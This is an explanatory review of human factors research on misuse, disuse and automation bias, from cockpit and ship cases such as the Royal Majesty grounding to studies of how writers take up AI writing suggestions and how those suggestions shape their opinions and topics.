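# Misuse and Disuse of AI Writing Suggestions, and Whether Making Writers Reflect Reduces Misuse

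## Use, misuse and disuse of automation

Misuse and disuse are two mistakes people make with automation, meaning machines that do work a person used to do. Misuse is relying on the machine when one should not, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would have helped. Both terms come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Misuse in this sense does not imply bad intent; a pilot who keeps trusting a faulty autopilot is misusing it.

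People who write with AI systems can make the same two mistakes. They may accept a suggested sentence without judging it (misuse), which can put a false claim or a borrowed opinion into the text, or they may reject every suggestion, including one that would have fixed a muddled paragraph (disuse). Some designers have tried to reduce misuse with interfaces that make writers pause, give reasons or notice the AI's influence on them. Testing whether these interfaces work requires a way to tell when a writer has relied too much on the AI, and most of the terms for describing this come from older research on cockpits, ships and factories.

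### The four categories

The terms "use", "misuse" and "disuse" go back to *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review by Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of Honeywell, a maker of aircraft and industrial controls. It covers work, such as that in aviation and process control, where a person supervises equipment that runs mostly by itself. Its purpose was to improve system design, training and policies about when to automate.

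Parasuraman and Riley defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust in the system, mental workload and the risk in the situation can all influence that decision. Parasuraman and Riley thought it difficult to predict who would use automation and when, because these factors interact and people differ a great deal.

*Misuse*, in their account, is overreliance on automation. The operator stops monitoring the system properly or lets it bias a decision. Later experimenters studied these failures as complacency and automation bias. How well people monitor depends on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation.

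*Automation abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a task without properly considering the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Bainbridge (1983) had already described the irony of this in process plants, where a designer may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient but still count on them to take over when conditions become abnormal. Abuse can also lead operators to misuse or disuse automation, so the operator who makes the mistake is not always to blame for it.

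### A case of misuse: the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review of why people rely on machines, gives the accident as an example of misplaced trust in automation. The details come from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

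The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from the ship's speed and compass heading alone. It signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps, and from then on showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated positions and no longer corrected for wind, current and sea, which pushed the ship slowly west-southwest. Nobody on the bridge noticed for well over a day.

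The crew did have checks. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the position from the GPS, so the plots could not reveal a GPS error. They also relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Both were now calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, was working, but the second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS.

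On the last evening the chief officer identified a radar target as the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights to one side and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer acted on neither report. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship struck a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

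The NTSB's finding of probable cause first cites the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge. It also cites the cruise line's failure to train them in those features, and deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures, which look more like automation abuse than misuse. The GPS unit had a switch for setting off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

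Two of Parasuraman and Riley's monitoring factors were present in this case. The sign that the GPS had changed state was small and quiet, and the system had been very reliable. The NTSB thought the officers may have believed that three and a half years of good service made a second source of position unnecessary. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) object to treating the voyage as a list of things the crew should have done, since such a list does not explain why they acted as they did. People mostly act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and resources. This is a fair objection to blaming the officers, but "misuse" still applies, because Lee and See define it as violating the automation's critical assumptions *inadvertently*. An officer can therefore misuse a receiver by relying on it at the wrong time, even for good reasons.

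### Rejecting automation that would have helped

According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause of disuse is the false alarm, and the trouble often begins when designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that a dangerous condition is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. An alarm catches it every time, but also goes off in 1 per cent of the safe checks. Over 10,000 checks the alarm will sound about 110 times, and only 10 of those alarms will be real. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right ten times out of eleven, and the eleventh time may be a disaster. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any rare event.)

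People also reject automation because of what it does to their work. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. They take the example from Shoshana Zuboff's fieldwork in workplaces that were adopting computers. Zuboff's earlier paper, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), describes a similar refusal in a bank. The bank had installed a system that could do many of the routine credit calculations for a department of twenty analysts. Its technologists thought they were freeing the analysts from the most mechanical part of the job, but six months later not one analyst had used the system. The analysts felt that it intruded on their "brain" work, and one asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?"

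That was disuse if the calculations were pure drudgery, but if analysts came to understand a client firm by doing the sums, perhaps they knew something the technologists did not. The same uncertainty arises with writers, many of whom work out what they think by writing it down.

Zuboff also describes a data analyst at a large bank who used the computer system but distrusted it so much that she redid most of its calculations by hand, which almost doubled the time a report took. Her behavior fell between accepting the system and rejecting it. Lee and See concede that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as on or off is a simplification that makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss.

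### Calibrated trust

Lee and See argue that appropriate reliance depends largely on how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is *calibrated* when its level corresponds to the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. Trust also needs *resolution*, meaning that it should change as capability changes. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time on one kind of task and 50 per cent on another, a user whose confidence only drops from 75 to 70 per cent has poor resolution. Finally, trust needs *specificity*, meaning that it should attach to particular functions and particular moments instead of to the system as a whole.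 A writer who trusts an AI system on commas but checks every reference it supplies has trust of high functional specificity.

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not have time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An interface designed to reduce misuse by making acceptance slower or more tiresome could therefore lower people's reliance on an AI system while leaving their trust as badly calibrated as before. In *The More You Know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) associate calibrated trust with the absence of both misuse and disuse, so a fall in one is weak evidence of better calibration unless the other is also measured.

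### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Researchers have since extended Parasuraman and Riley's terms from autopilots to AI advice. For instance, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* draws on them for AI agents in decisions under time pressure. Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four possible results.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
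|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse | Appropriate rejection |

The bottom-left cell is overreliance in the narrow sense of accepting incorrect AI output. This is the form of misuse that an experimenter can count.

The table classifies outcomes regardless of how the person reached them. An officer who plots a chart from GPS without checking it is in the top-left cell while the GPS is right and in the bottom-left cell when a loose cable makes it wrong, even though his habits haven't changed. Experimenters therefore have to include some wrong advice on purpose, or careless and careful acceptance will look the same.

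They also have to report both rows. Imagine that an AI system gives 100 suggestions, of which 80 are sound and 20 flawed. With an ordinary interface people accept 88 of them. Three new interfaces, each meant to make people think, all bring that number down to 66. (These figures are invented too.)

| Interface | Sound accepted (of 80) | Flawed accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Mistakes of both kinds |
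|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 | 16 | 88 | 24 |
| A | 50 | 16 | 66 | 46 |
| B | 54 | 12 | 66 | 38 |
| C | 64 | 2 | 66 | 18 |

The total number of accepted suggestions falls equally with all three new interfaces, so it can't show which of them works best. With Interface A, people accept as many flawed suggestions as before and reject 22 more sound ones. Interface B cuts acceptance of both kinds by a quarter, so misuse falls from 16 cases to 12, but disuse rises from 8 to 26. Only Interface C much improves *discrimination*, which means accepting sound suggestions more often than flawed ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 10 percentage points with the ordinary interface (90 per cent against 80). It shrinks to 7.5 points with Interface B and grows to 70 with Interface C (80 per cent against 10).

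Interface B prevents 4 bad acceptances but also 18 good ones, so it is still worth having if a bad acceptance does more than four and a half times the harm of a lost good one. That is easy to believe of decisions on a ship's bridge, but much less so of the wording of a routine email.

### Three forms of writing suggestion

How easy it is to fill in such a table for writing depends partly on how the AI's text is presented. An *inline suggestion* appears at the cursor as the person writes, often in grey, and may be a few words or a whole sentence. The writer presses a key to accept it or carries on typing. A single document can involve hundreds of these decisions, and software can log each one.

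A *draft* comes all at once, usually in reply to a request, either as finished prose or as an outline for the writer to fill in. The writer pastes it in and then changes a lot, a little or nothing, so there may be no moment of acceptance to record. Even a heavily reworded draft can keep the AI's structure and argument. Reliance on a draft is therefore an extreme form of Lee and See's graded reliance.

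With a *list of proposed revisions*, the AI system suggests changes to text the writer has already written. This form fits the table most closely, because the original wording stays available for comparison and the writer accepts or rejects each change separately.

Even then, someone has to label the rows of the table by judging which suggestions were right. That requires *ground truth*, a correct answer fixed independently of the user. The Royal Majesty had an actual position, whatever its officers believed. Some AI writing suggestions also have a correct answer, such as a date, a spelling or the source of a quotation, but most of an opinion essay or a letter of condolence does not. Suppose someone is writing about whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the AI suggests a sentence about the losses shopkeepers would suffer. The sentence is fluent, relevant and free of errors,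 but the writer had been about to say something else. A writer who accepts it may be adopting a good point or starting an essay they do not quite believe. An experimenter cannot tell which from the sentence alone, and so needs a substitute for the correct answer in order to count misuse.

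## Why people over-rely on automation

Most experiments on overreliance use simulated cockpits and similar tasks so that the experimenter can decide when the automation will be wrong and count how many of its failures people catch. Much of this research dates from the 1990s, and the aids were simple programs that displayed a warning or named a button to press. Even so, they let researchers observe what people stop doing once a machine is helping them.

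### Too many things to watch

Parasuraman studied overreliance before his 1997 review with Riley. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a desktop computer simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine detected system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

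*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how the experimenters varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants it always detected 87.5 per cent (missing 2 in 16), for others it always detected 56.25 per cent (missing 7 in 16), and for the rest it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with a changing one. It made no difference whether the constant rate was high or low, so people relied too much even on a routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions.

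The researchers called this *complacency*, or checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In a follow-up, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) suggested that all participants may have started with the same trust in the automated routine, and that those who saw its performance fluctuate became more sceptical and watched it more closely. Dzindolet and colleagues report that making the signs of failure more noticeable did not help.

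Trust can't be the whole explanation, though. Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system, and they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. They had as much reason to trust the automation as the other participants did, but they didn't have to attend to a joystick or fuel gauge at the same time.

Writers also have to do several things at once. Someone halfway through a paragraph may be trying to remember the next point and worrying about the tone when a suggestion appears. The comparison with a cockpit is loose, because an inline suggestion appears where the writer is looking, while a gauge sits off to one side. A busy writer will probably notice the suggestion but may not check whatever would show it to be wrong, such as the source it misreports or an earlier sentence it contradicts.

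### Errors of omission and commission

In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons. They picked the first, which was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began turning towards it and soon hit a mountain. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the choice as an "overlearned" behaviour, meaning that the crew took the computer's first option out of habit.

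Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation, coined the term *automation bias* in 1996 for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. They distinguished two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid hasn't flagged it. For example, a writer might not reread a paragraph because the spelling checker has underlined nothing in it. In an error of *commission*, a person follows an aid that is wrong, either without checking other information or despite contrary information. A writer does this by accepting a "correction" that replaces the right word with a wrong one.

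Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes several of these experiments in detail. In one, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

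Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all 6.

Yet students gave more correct responses overall with the aid. Those who had it gave about 11 more than those who did not on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. They would have been better off without it only if a mistake on one of those 12 events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88.

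These students also underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they believed that it announced about 81 per cent. This fits poorly with accounts, such as Lee and See's, that trace misuse mainly to overtrust, because it suggests that people can underestimate a machine and still rely on it to watch for them.

### Not looking, or looking and not believing

People can follow a computer's wrong instruction while a gauge shows the right answer, either because they don't look at the gauge or because they look at it and believe the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these two causes by showing people both sources in writing, so that nobody could miss either.

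Seventy students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which differed in how reliable each source was and how far away the nearest airport was. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the choices were split almost evenly. Students followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable.

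Similar stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave the same result. But in these stories, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, and people often leaned towards acting, whichever source recommended it. Part of what looks like deference to a computer may therefore be a preference for action, since warning systems usually recommend acting. Writing suggestions are similar, because they nearly always propose adding or changing words.

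Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction mostly do so because they didn't look at the other evidence, rather than because they weighed it and dismissed it. She found this encouraging because a better design might get people to look, whereas showing them more evidence would do little good if they discounted whatever contradicted the computer. The support for her conclusion is indirect. The students chose between imaginary engines and knew the exact reliability of each source, which hardly anyone using an AI system does. The average result also doesn't show that some students tended to side with the computer and others with the gauges.

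Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make a similar distinction between *weak* and *strong* automation bias. The bias is weak when people follow an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence against it, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form resembles complacency and is plausibly a kind of negligence. Showing the contrary evidence on screen should help with weak bias, but much less with strong bias.

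Writers, though, often have no contrary evidence to check, because the alternative to a suggested sentence may be one they haven't thought of yet. The closest older research is a flight-planning study by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), which Dzindolet and colleagues describe. Many pilots who received a poor route from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no suggestion. They failed to think of other routes as much as they failed to check the suggested one, and no gauge would have corrected that.

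### Training, reminders and accountability

Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid would make them do so. The 144 students flew the simulation either alone or in crews of two. One group learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and another that they *must*. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

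The order to verify, the word on the screen and the presence of a second crew member made no difference. The co-pilot's duties included monitoring, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Only the lesson about errors had an effect. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group taught that they could check and 3.31 in the group taught that they must. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal article on crews, likewise reports that training reduced only commission errors and that teams were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid had not flagged.

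The difference may arise because a wrong instruction prompts people to remember their training, whereas nothing prompts them when the aid gives no instruction. Similarly, a warning attached to an AI suggestion can't draw attention to a mistake in a sentence where the system suggested no change.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping forms of the same problem, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had previously tended to treat automation bias as another flaw in decision-making. They found that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

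Training can reduce over-reliance, so "cannot prevent" is right only in the sense that no training has eliminated it. Skitka's lesson cut commission errors by about a third, but the students who received it still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report whether they also ignored more of the right ones, so the lesson may have helped them tell right instructions from wrong ones, or it may only have made them more suspicious of all the aid's instructions.

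Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on screens. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But when the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and their handling of the automation had checked more and made fewer errors.

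I'd be cautious about concluding that accountability works when people feel it but not when it is imposed on them. The comparison based on how accountable pilots felt was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both check their instruments and say that they feel responsible, without either causing the other. Imposing accountability may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, sometimes with their lives. A student with no stake in the outcome might respond differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that requiring a written reason for accepting a sentence will make writers feel responsible for it.

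### Whether checking seems worth the effort

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed a framework for the US Army in which reliance on an aid results from several comparisons. A person first compares how reliable the aid seems with how reliable they expect to be alone, which determines the aid's *perceived utility*. People who overrate the aid relative to themselves tend to misuse it, and those who underrate it tend to disuse it.

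Both estimates are prone to error. People generally overrate their own abilities, which pushes them towards disuse. But many also expect a lot from machines they have not tried. In one experiment, Dzindolet and her colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs. Some students expected help from a computer program and others from a previous participant, and all knew their helper was imperfect. Those expecting the program predicted it would make about 14 mistakes, while those expecting a person predicted about 46.

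The framework's second comparison, about effort, comes from research on *social loafing*, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone. People put in effort when they think it is needed, when success will bring them something, and when the result is worth the work. Effort is harder when they are tired or bored, or have other tasks to do. A capable machine makes a person's own effort seem unnecessary, just as a capable colleague does.

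In a loafing experiment with a task fairly close to writing, Harkins and Petty (1982) asked people to think of uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. People in groups produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a detached doorknob. The proposed explanation is that a difficult task makes each person feel needed. If the same holds for people working with AI, writers would rely on it most for the paragraphs they find easiest, such as the opening of a routine email, and much of that reliance would be harmless.

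The students in Skitka's simulation showed some signs of loafing. The more strongly they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map, the more wrong instructions they followed. The correlation was 0.66, which is high for a questionnaire measure. But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

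The framework also predicts that higher stakes will make people rely less on an aid, because the outcome becomes worth more effort. More effort does not guarantee better judgement, however, and Dzindolet and colleagues expected disuse to be the bigger problem in combat. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned their automated systems off. They had not tested the effect of stakes. Some of their experiments rewarded correct decisions, but none varied the size of the reward.

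*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three ways people make bad decisions about automation. They may not realise they have a choice, they may misjudge the value of the options, or they may knowingly choose the worse option. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase by reflex has hardly noticed a choice, so feedback about the AI's accuracy is unlikely to help them. It might help a writer who overrates the AI. The third kind would include a student who knows that an AI summary is worse than one they could write themselves, but hands it in anyway because it is late. An interface that makes this student stop and think would give them no new information.

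### Rejecting an aid that performs better

In one version of the soldier experiment, students saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second, then the program's verdict, and then gave their own. The program was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students erred 27 per cent of the time when the program was wrong and 13 per cent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took this to mean that misuse was more common than disuse. The program's reliability did not change the pattern.

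In other versions, students gave their own answer before seeing the program's. At the end they chose whether to be paid, in cafeteria coupons, for their own performance or the program's on ten randomly chosen photographs. Even when they had learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. Moes and colleagues (1999) similarly found that 67 per cent of students ignored the decisions of an aid that had made half as many mistakes as they had over 200 trials.

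Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. They argue that people can use the program's verdict as a shortcut only if they see it before committing to their own. Timing may be part of the explanation, but the experiments also differed in what students had to decide. In the first, students judged one photograph at a time with the program's answer in front of them, while in the later ones they made a single decision about whether to bet on their own record or the program's. A student could easily take a hint about a blurry photograph and still not want their pay to depend on a computer's work.

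Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment said they trusted the program less than themselves, a reason the framework would predict. But some also felt that they *ought* to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for their own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". About 17 per cent of those working with the program gave a moral reason like this, as did 44 per cent of those whose helper was another person. Many writers would likewise feel that they ought to write the sentences they put their name to. That reason doesn't depend on how good the sentence is, so evidence that the AI writes well will not change their minds, and perhaps it shouldn't.

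False alarms are a more familiar cause of disuse. People who have heard too many learn to ignore the alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss and colleagues (1995) reduced this effect by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed ones because they interrupt people, while an alarm's failure to sound may go unnoticed for years. A grammar checker that flags the writer's own surname is likely to lose more goodwill than one that misses a dangling participle.

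Visible errors should be especially damaging when people expected an aid to be nearly perfect. Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, predicted that trust would fall quickly after a failure and recover slowly. John Lee and Neville Moray tested this in 1992 and 1994 with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which people ran for two hours a day over three days. Each of the plant's three subsystems could run manually or automatically, and one of them failed from time to time in either mode. People rarely switched modes during a session, even after a failure. Whether they used the automation depended on how they rated it compared with themselves, which fits the framework better than a simple loss of trust would.

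Showing people how well a program performs can reduce disuse. When Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) showed students how much better the program was doing, either after every photograph or at the end of all 200, fewer of them rejected it. This remedy depends on having a score to show, and a writer who turns down a good suggestion will usually never find out that it was good.

### How much checking is enough

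All of this research assumes that people should have checked more than they did. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged that assumption in 2000. If an aid is highly reliable, it may be rational to attend to something else, even though this means sometimes missing a failure. Suppose that a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds and a pilot looks at it every twenty, because the joystick needs attention the rest of the time. The pilot will miss about half of the warnings. Whether the pilot is complacent depends on whether looking every twenty seconds is often enough, which the missed warnings alone can't show. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes the two researchers' objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator. The article also points out that some people who use the word never define it.

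Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raise a related objection in *Human factors and folk models*. They argue that complacency is a folk explanation, which renames the behaviour without explaining it. The officers of the Royal Majesty supposedly failed to check the GPS because they were complacent, but the evidence for their complacency is that they failed to check it. Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) attributed their field's troubles to its habit of treating people as components of a work system, a mechanical analogy they trace to Newton and the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie. The two complaints seem connected, because calling officers complacent treats them as components that are faulty if they don't do a specified job, when an officer on a ship's bridge has several jobs and must decide which to neglect.

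The usual reply to this objection is to measure checking directly instead of inferring complacency from accidents. Some researchers track people's eye movements to see how much they watch the relevant instruments. Others compare how often a person checks with how often they should, given the task, and count only a shortfall as complacency. This avoids the circularity, since whether a person was complacent no longer depends on whether they had an accident. But someone has to calculate the right amount of checking, which is seldom easy outside a laboratory.

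Skitka's first experiment partly tests whether people rely on an aid to free attention for other work. If the students with the aid had been doing this, we might expect them to track better. Their tracking was no better than that of students without the aid, and they found the task just as difficult and said they tried just as hard. This looks more like lost vigilance than sensible use of attention. However, the students were there for course credit and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button, so perhaps very little checking was the right amount for them.

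A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in fifty of the references an AI system supplies is wrong, and that each takes two minutes to look up. If a wrong reference would take the writer an hour of correspondence to correct, skipping the check saves 2 minutes and loses 1.2 on average, so the writer is right to skip it. If it would take five hours, skipping loses 6 minutes on average, and the writer should look it up. Accepting the same reference unchecked would therefore be misuse in a journal article but not in notes for a friend. References are also easier to check than suggestions for which there is nothing to look up.

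## How AI suggestions enter a writer's text

When writers can't check a suggested sentence by looking something up, they have to judge it some other way, often before they have decided what they want to say. Knowing how people write without suggestions helps show what a suggestion changes.

### Writing without suggestions

Around 1980, Linda Flower and John Hayes developed a model of the mental work of writing that researchers still use for comparison. In this model, the topic and intended audience prompt the writer to search their memory. The writer puts what comes to mind into words, reads them back, and often searches again. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, divide this work among a *proposer*, which generates ideas, a *translator*, which puts them into language, a *transcriber*, which gets the words onto the page, and an *evaluator*, which judges the result.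 One person plays all four roles, in no fixed order. Someone writing about social media might remember a friend they met online, try a sentence about loneliness, dislike it, and realise that they want to write about shyness.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later added working memory, transcription and motivation to the model, and removed planning and reviewing as separate processes. In both versions, the writer's own memory supplies most of the ideas.

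### A suggestion fills the pause

An inline assistant can do the first three of these jobs, leaving the writer to do the evaluator's. To find out how this changes writing, Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people in the US and UK to write a post about the effect of social media on society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion page. An assistant using GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers deliberately biased the suggestions, so that some writers were shown text in which social media is good for society and others text in which it is bad.

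Immediately after the session, each writer watched a replay of it, in which the suggestions appeared as they had the first time. The interviewer stopped the replay at moments such as when the writer accepted a suggestion or deleted text, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

People often pause to think, so the suggestions tended to appear while they were looking for an idea. One writer with professional training in writing complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer tried typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

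In the cockpit experiments, people missed the automation's failures because they were attending to something else. Writers, however, attend to the AI's suggestion instead of their own half-formed idea. The closest parallel is the flight-planning study in which pilots who received a poor route explored fewer alternatives.

The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. The logs came from an earlier experiment with nearly the same task, which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) describe in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269.

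Writers seem to have spent part of the missing time reading suggestions, which were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people writing without an assistant, and found that ordinary pauses would account for 72 of those seconds. They attributed the other 40 or so to judging the suggestions. Writers may have spent some of that time waiting, because the editor revealed each suggestion letter by letter.

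In the framework that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed, saving effort is one of the main reasons people rely on machines. The writers did say that judging a sentence was easier than composing one. They saved little time, however, so the main benefit was having less composing to do.

### Agreement as the test

Most of the interviewed writers accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. Some required only that it not contradict anything they meant to say. This test is easy to pass because a person can agree with hundreds of sentences about social media, far more than fit in a short post.

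Bhat and colleagues relate this behaviour to automation bias and to *satisficing*, settling for an option that is good enough. It resembles automation bias because the writers used a machine's output as a shortcut instead of doing their own search. But the students who followed the wrong instructions in Skitka's simulation made a mistake that anyone could verify from the gauges. A writer who accepts a sentence they agree with has made no such mistake, even if they would have written something better without it.

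A suggestion entered the text only if the writer pressed a key or clicked a button, and it disappeared if they kept typing. One writer nevertheless described the suggestions as "more like a default". Perhaps a finished sentence at the cursor already feels like part of the text, so rejecting it feels like deleting something.

Some writers also came to trust the assistant because they admired its prose. One thought it wrote like someone who had researched the topic. Operators can usually judge a machine by how often it has been right, but these writers could judge the assistant only by its style, and fluent sentences are poor evidence of knowledge. One writer read each suggestion in full for about the first four sentences, then began pressing tab without reading to the end. This looks a lot like the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed after about 20 minutes with a steady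 automated routine.

Three of the 19 writers reacted in the opposite way and found the assistant a constant intrusion. One disagreed with its opinions, one thought them unoriginal, and the trained writer said that it kept taking the text in the wrong direction. Unlike people in the older research, who turned against alarms that had been wrong too often, these three turned against suggestions that may have been sound but didn't match what they wanted to say. Their reaction counts as disuse only if the suggestions would have helped them, which can't be determined from the interviews.

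### Ideas that remain after editing or rejection

Writers often edited the suggestions they accepted by shortening sentences, swapping "however" for "but", or replacing words with ones they used more often. They usually kept the idea. One writer accepted a sentence that began "overall, social media is good for society", then deleted "overall" because they were not sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit weakened the claim, but the post still started from the opinion the assistant had suggested.

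Accepting a suggestion also affected what the writer wrote next. After accepting a general remark about social media connecting people, the same writer felt a need to explain it and described a personal experience. In the Flower and Hayes model, a memory like this might have given the writer the idea. Here the writer used it to support an idea the assistant had supplied. Bhat and colleagues call this way of working *reactive writing*.

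Suggestions could also affect writers who reject them. Two writers who disliked the view of social media in the assistant's suggestions began arguing against it, and so wrote about subjects the suggestions had introduced. The table of right and wrong acceptances has no clear place for this effect and would record only a rejection. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of how closely a text resembles the AI's output, but these could also miss the effect when writers rebut a suggestion in their own words.

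The researchers looked for such effects in the logs by sorting the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics, such as mental health and bullying, with the help of language models. They then compared the topics each writer had seen in suggestions with the topics that writer covered. The odds that a topic appeared in the finished essay were 3.97 times as high if the assistant had made at least one suggestion about it. When the researchers counted only text that writers had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

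Odds exaggerate differences if they are read as probabilities. Suppose that a topic appears in 20 per cent of essays when the writer has seen no suggestion about it (an invented figure). Odds 3.97 times as high would raise that to about 50 per cent, and odds 1.65 times as high to about 29 per cent. The link between suggestions and topics was therefore much weaker in the writers' own text, but it did not disappear.

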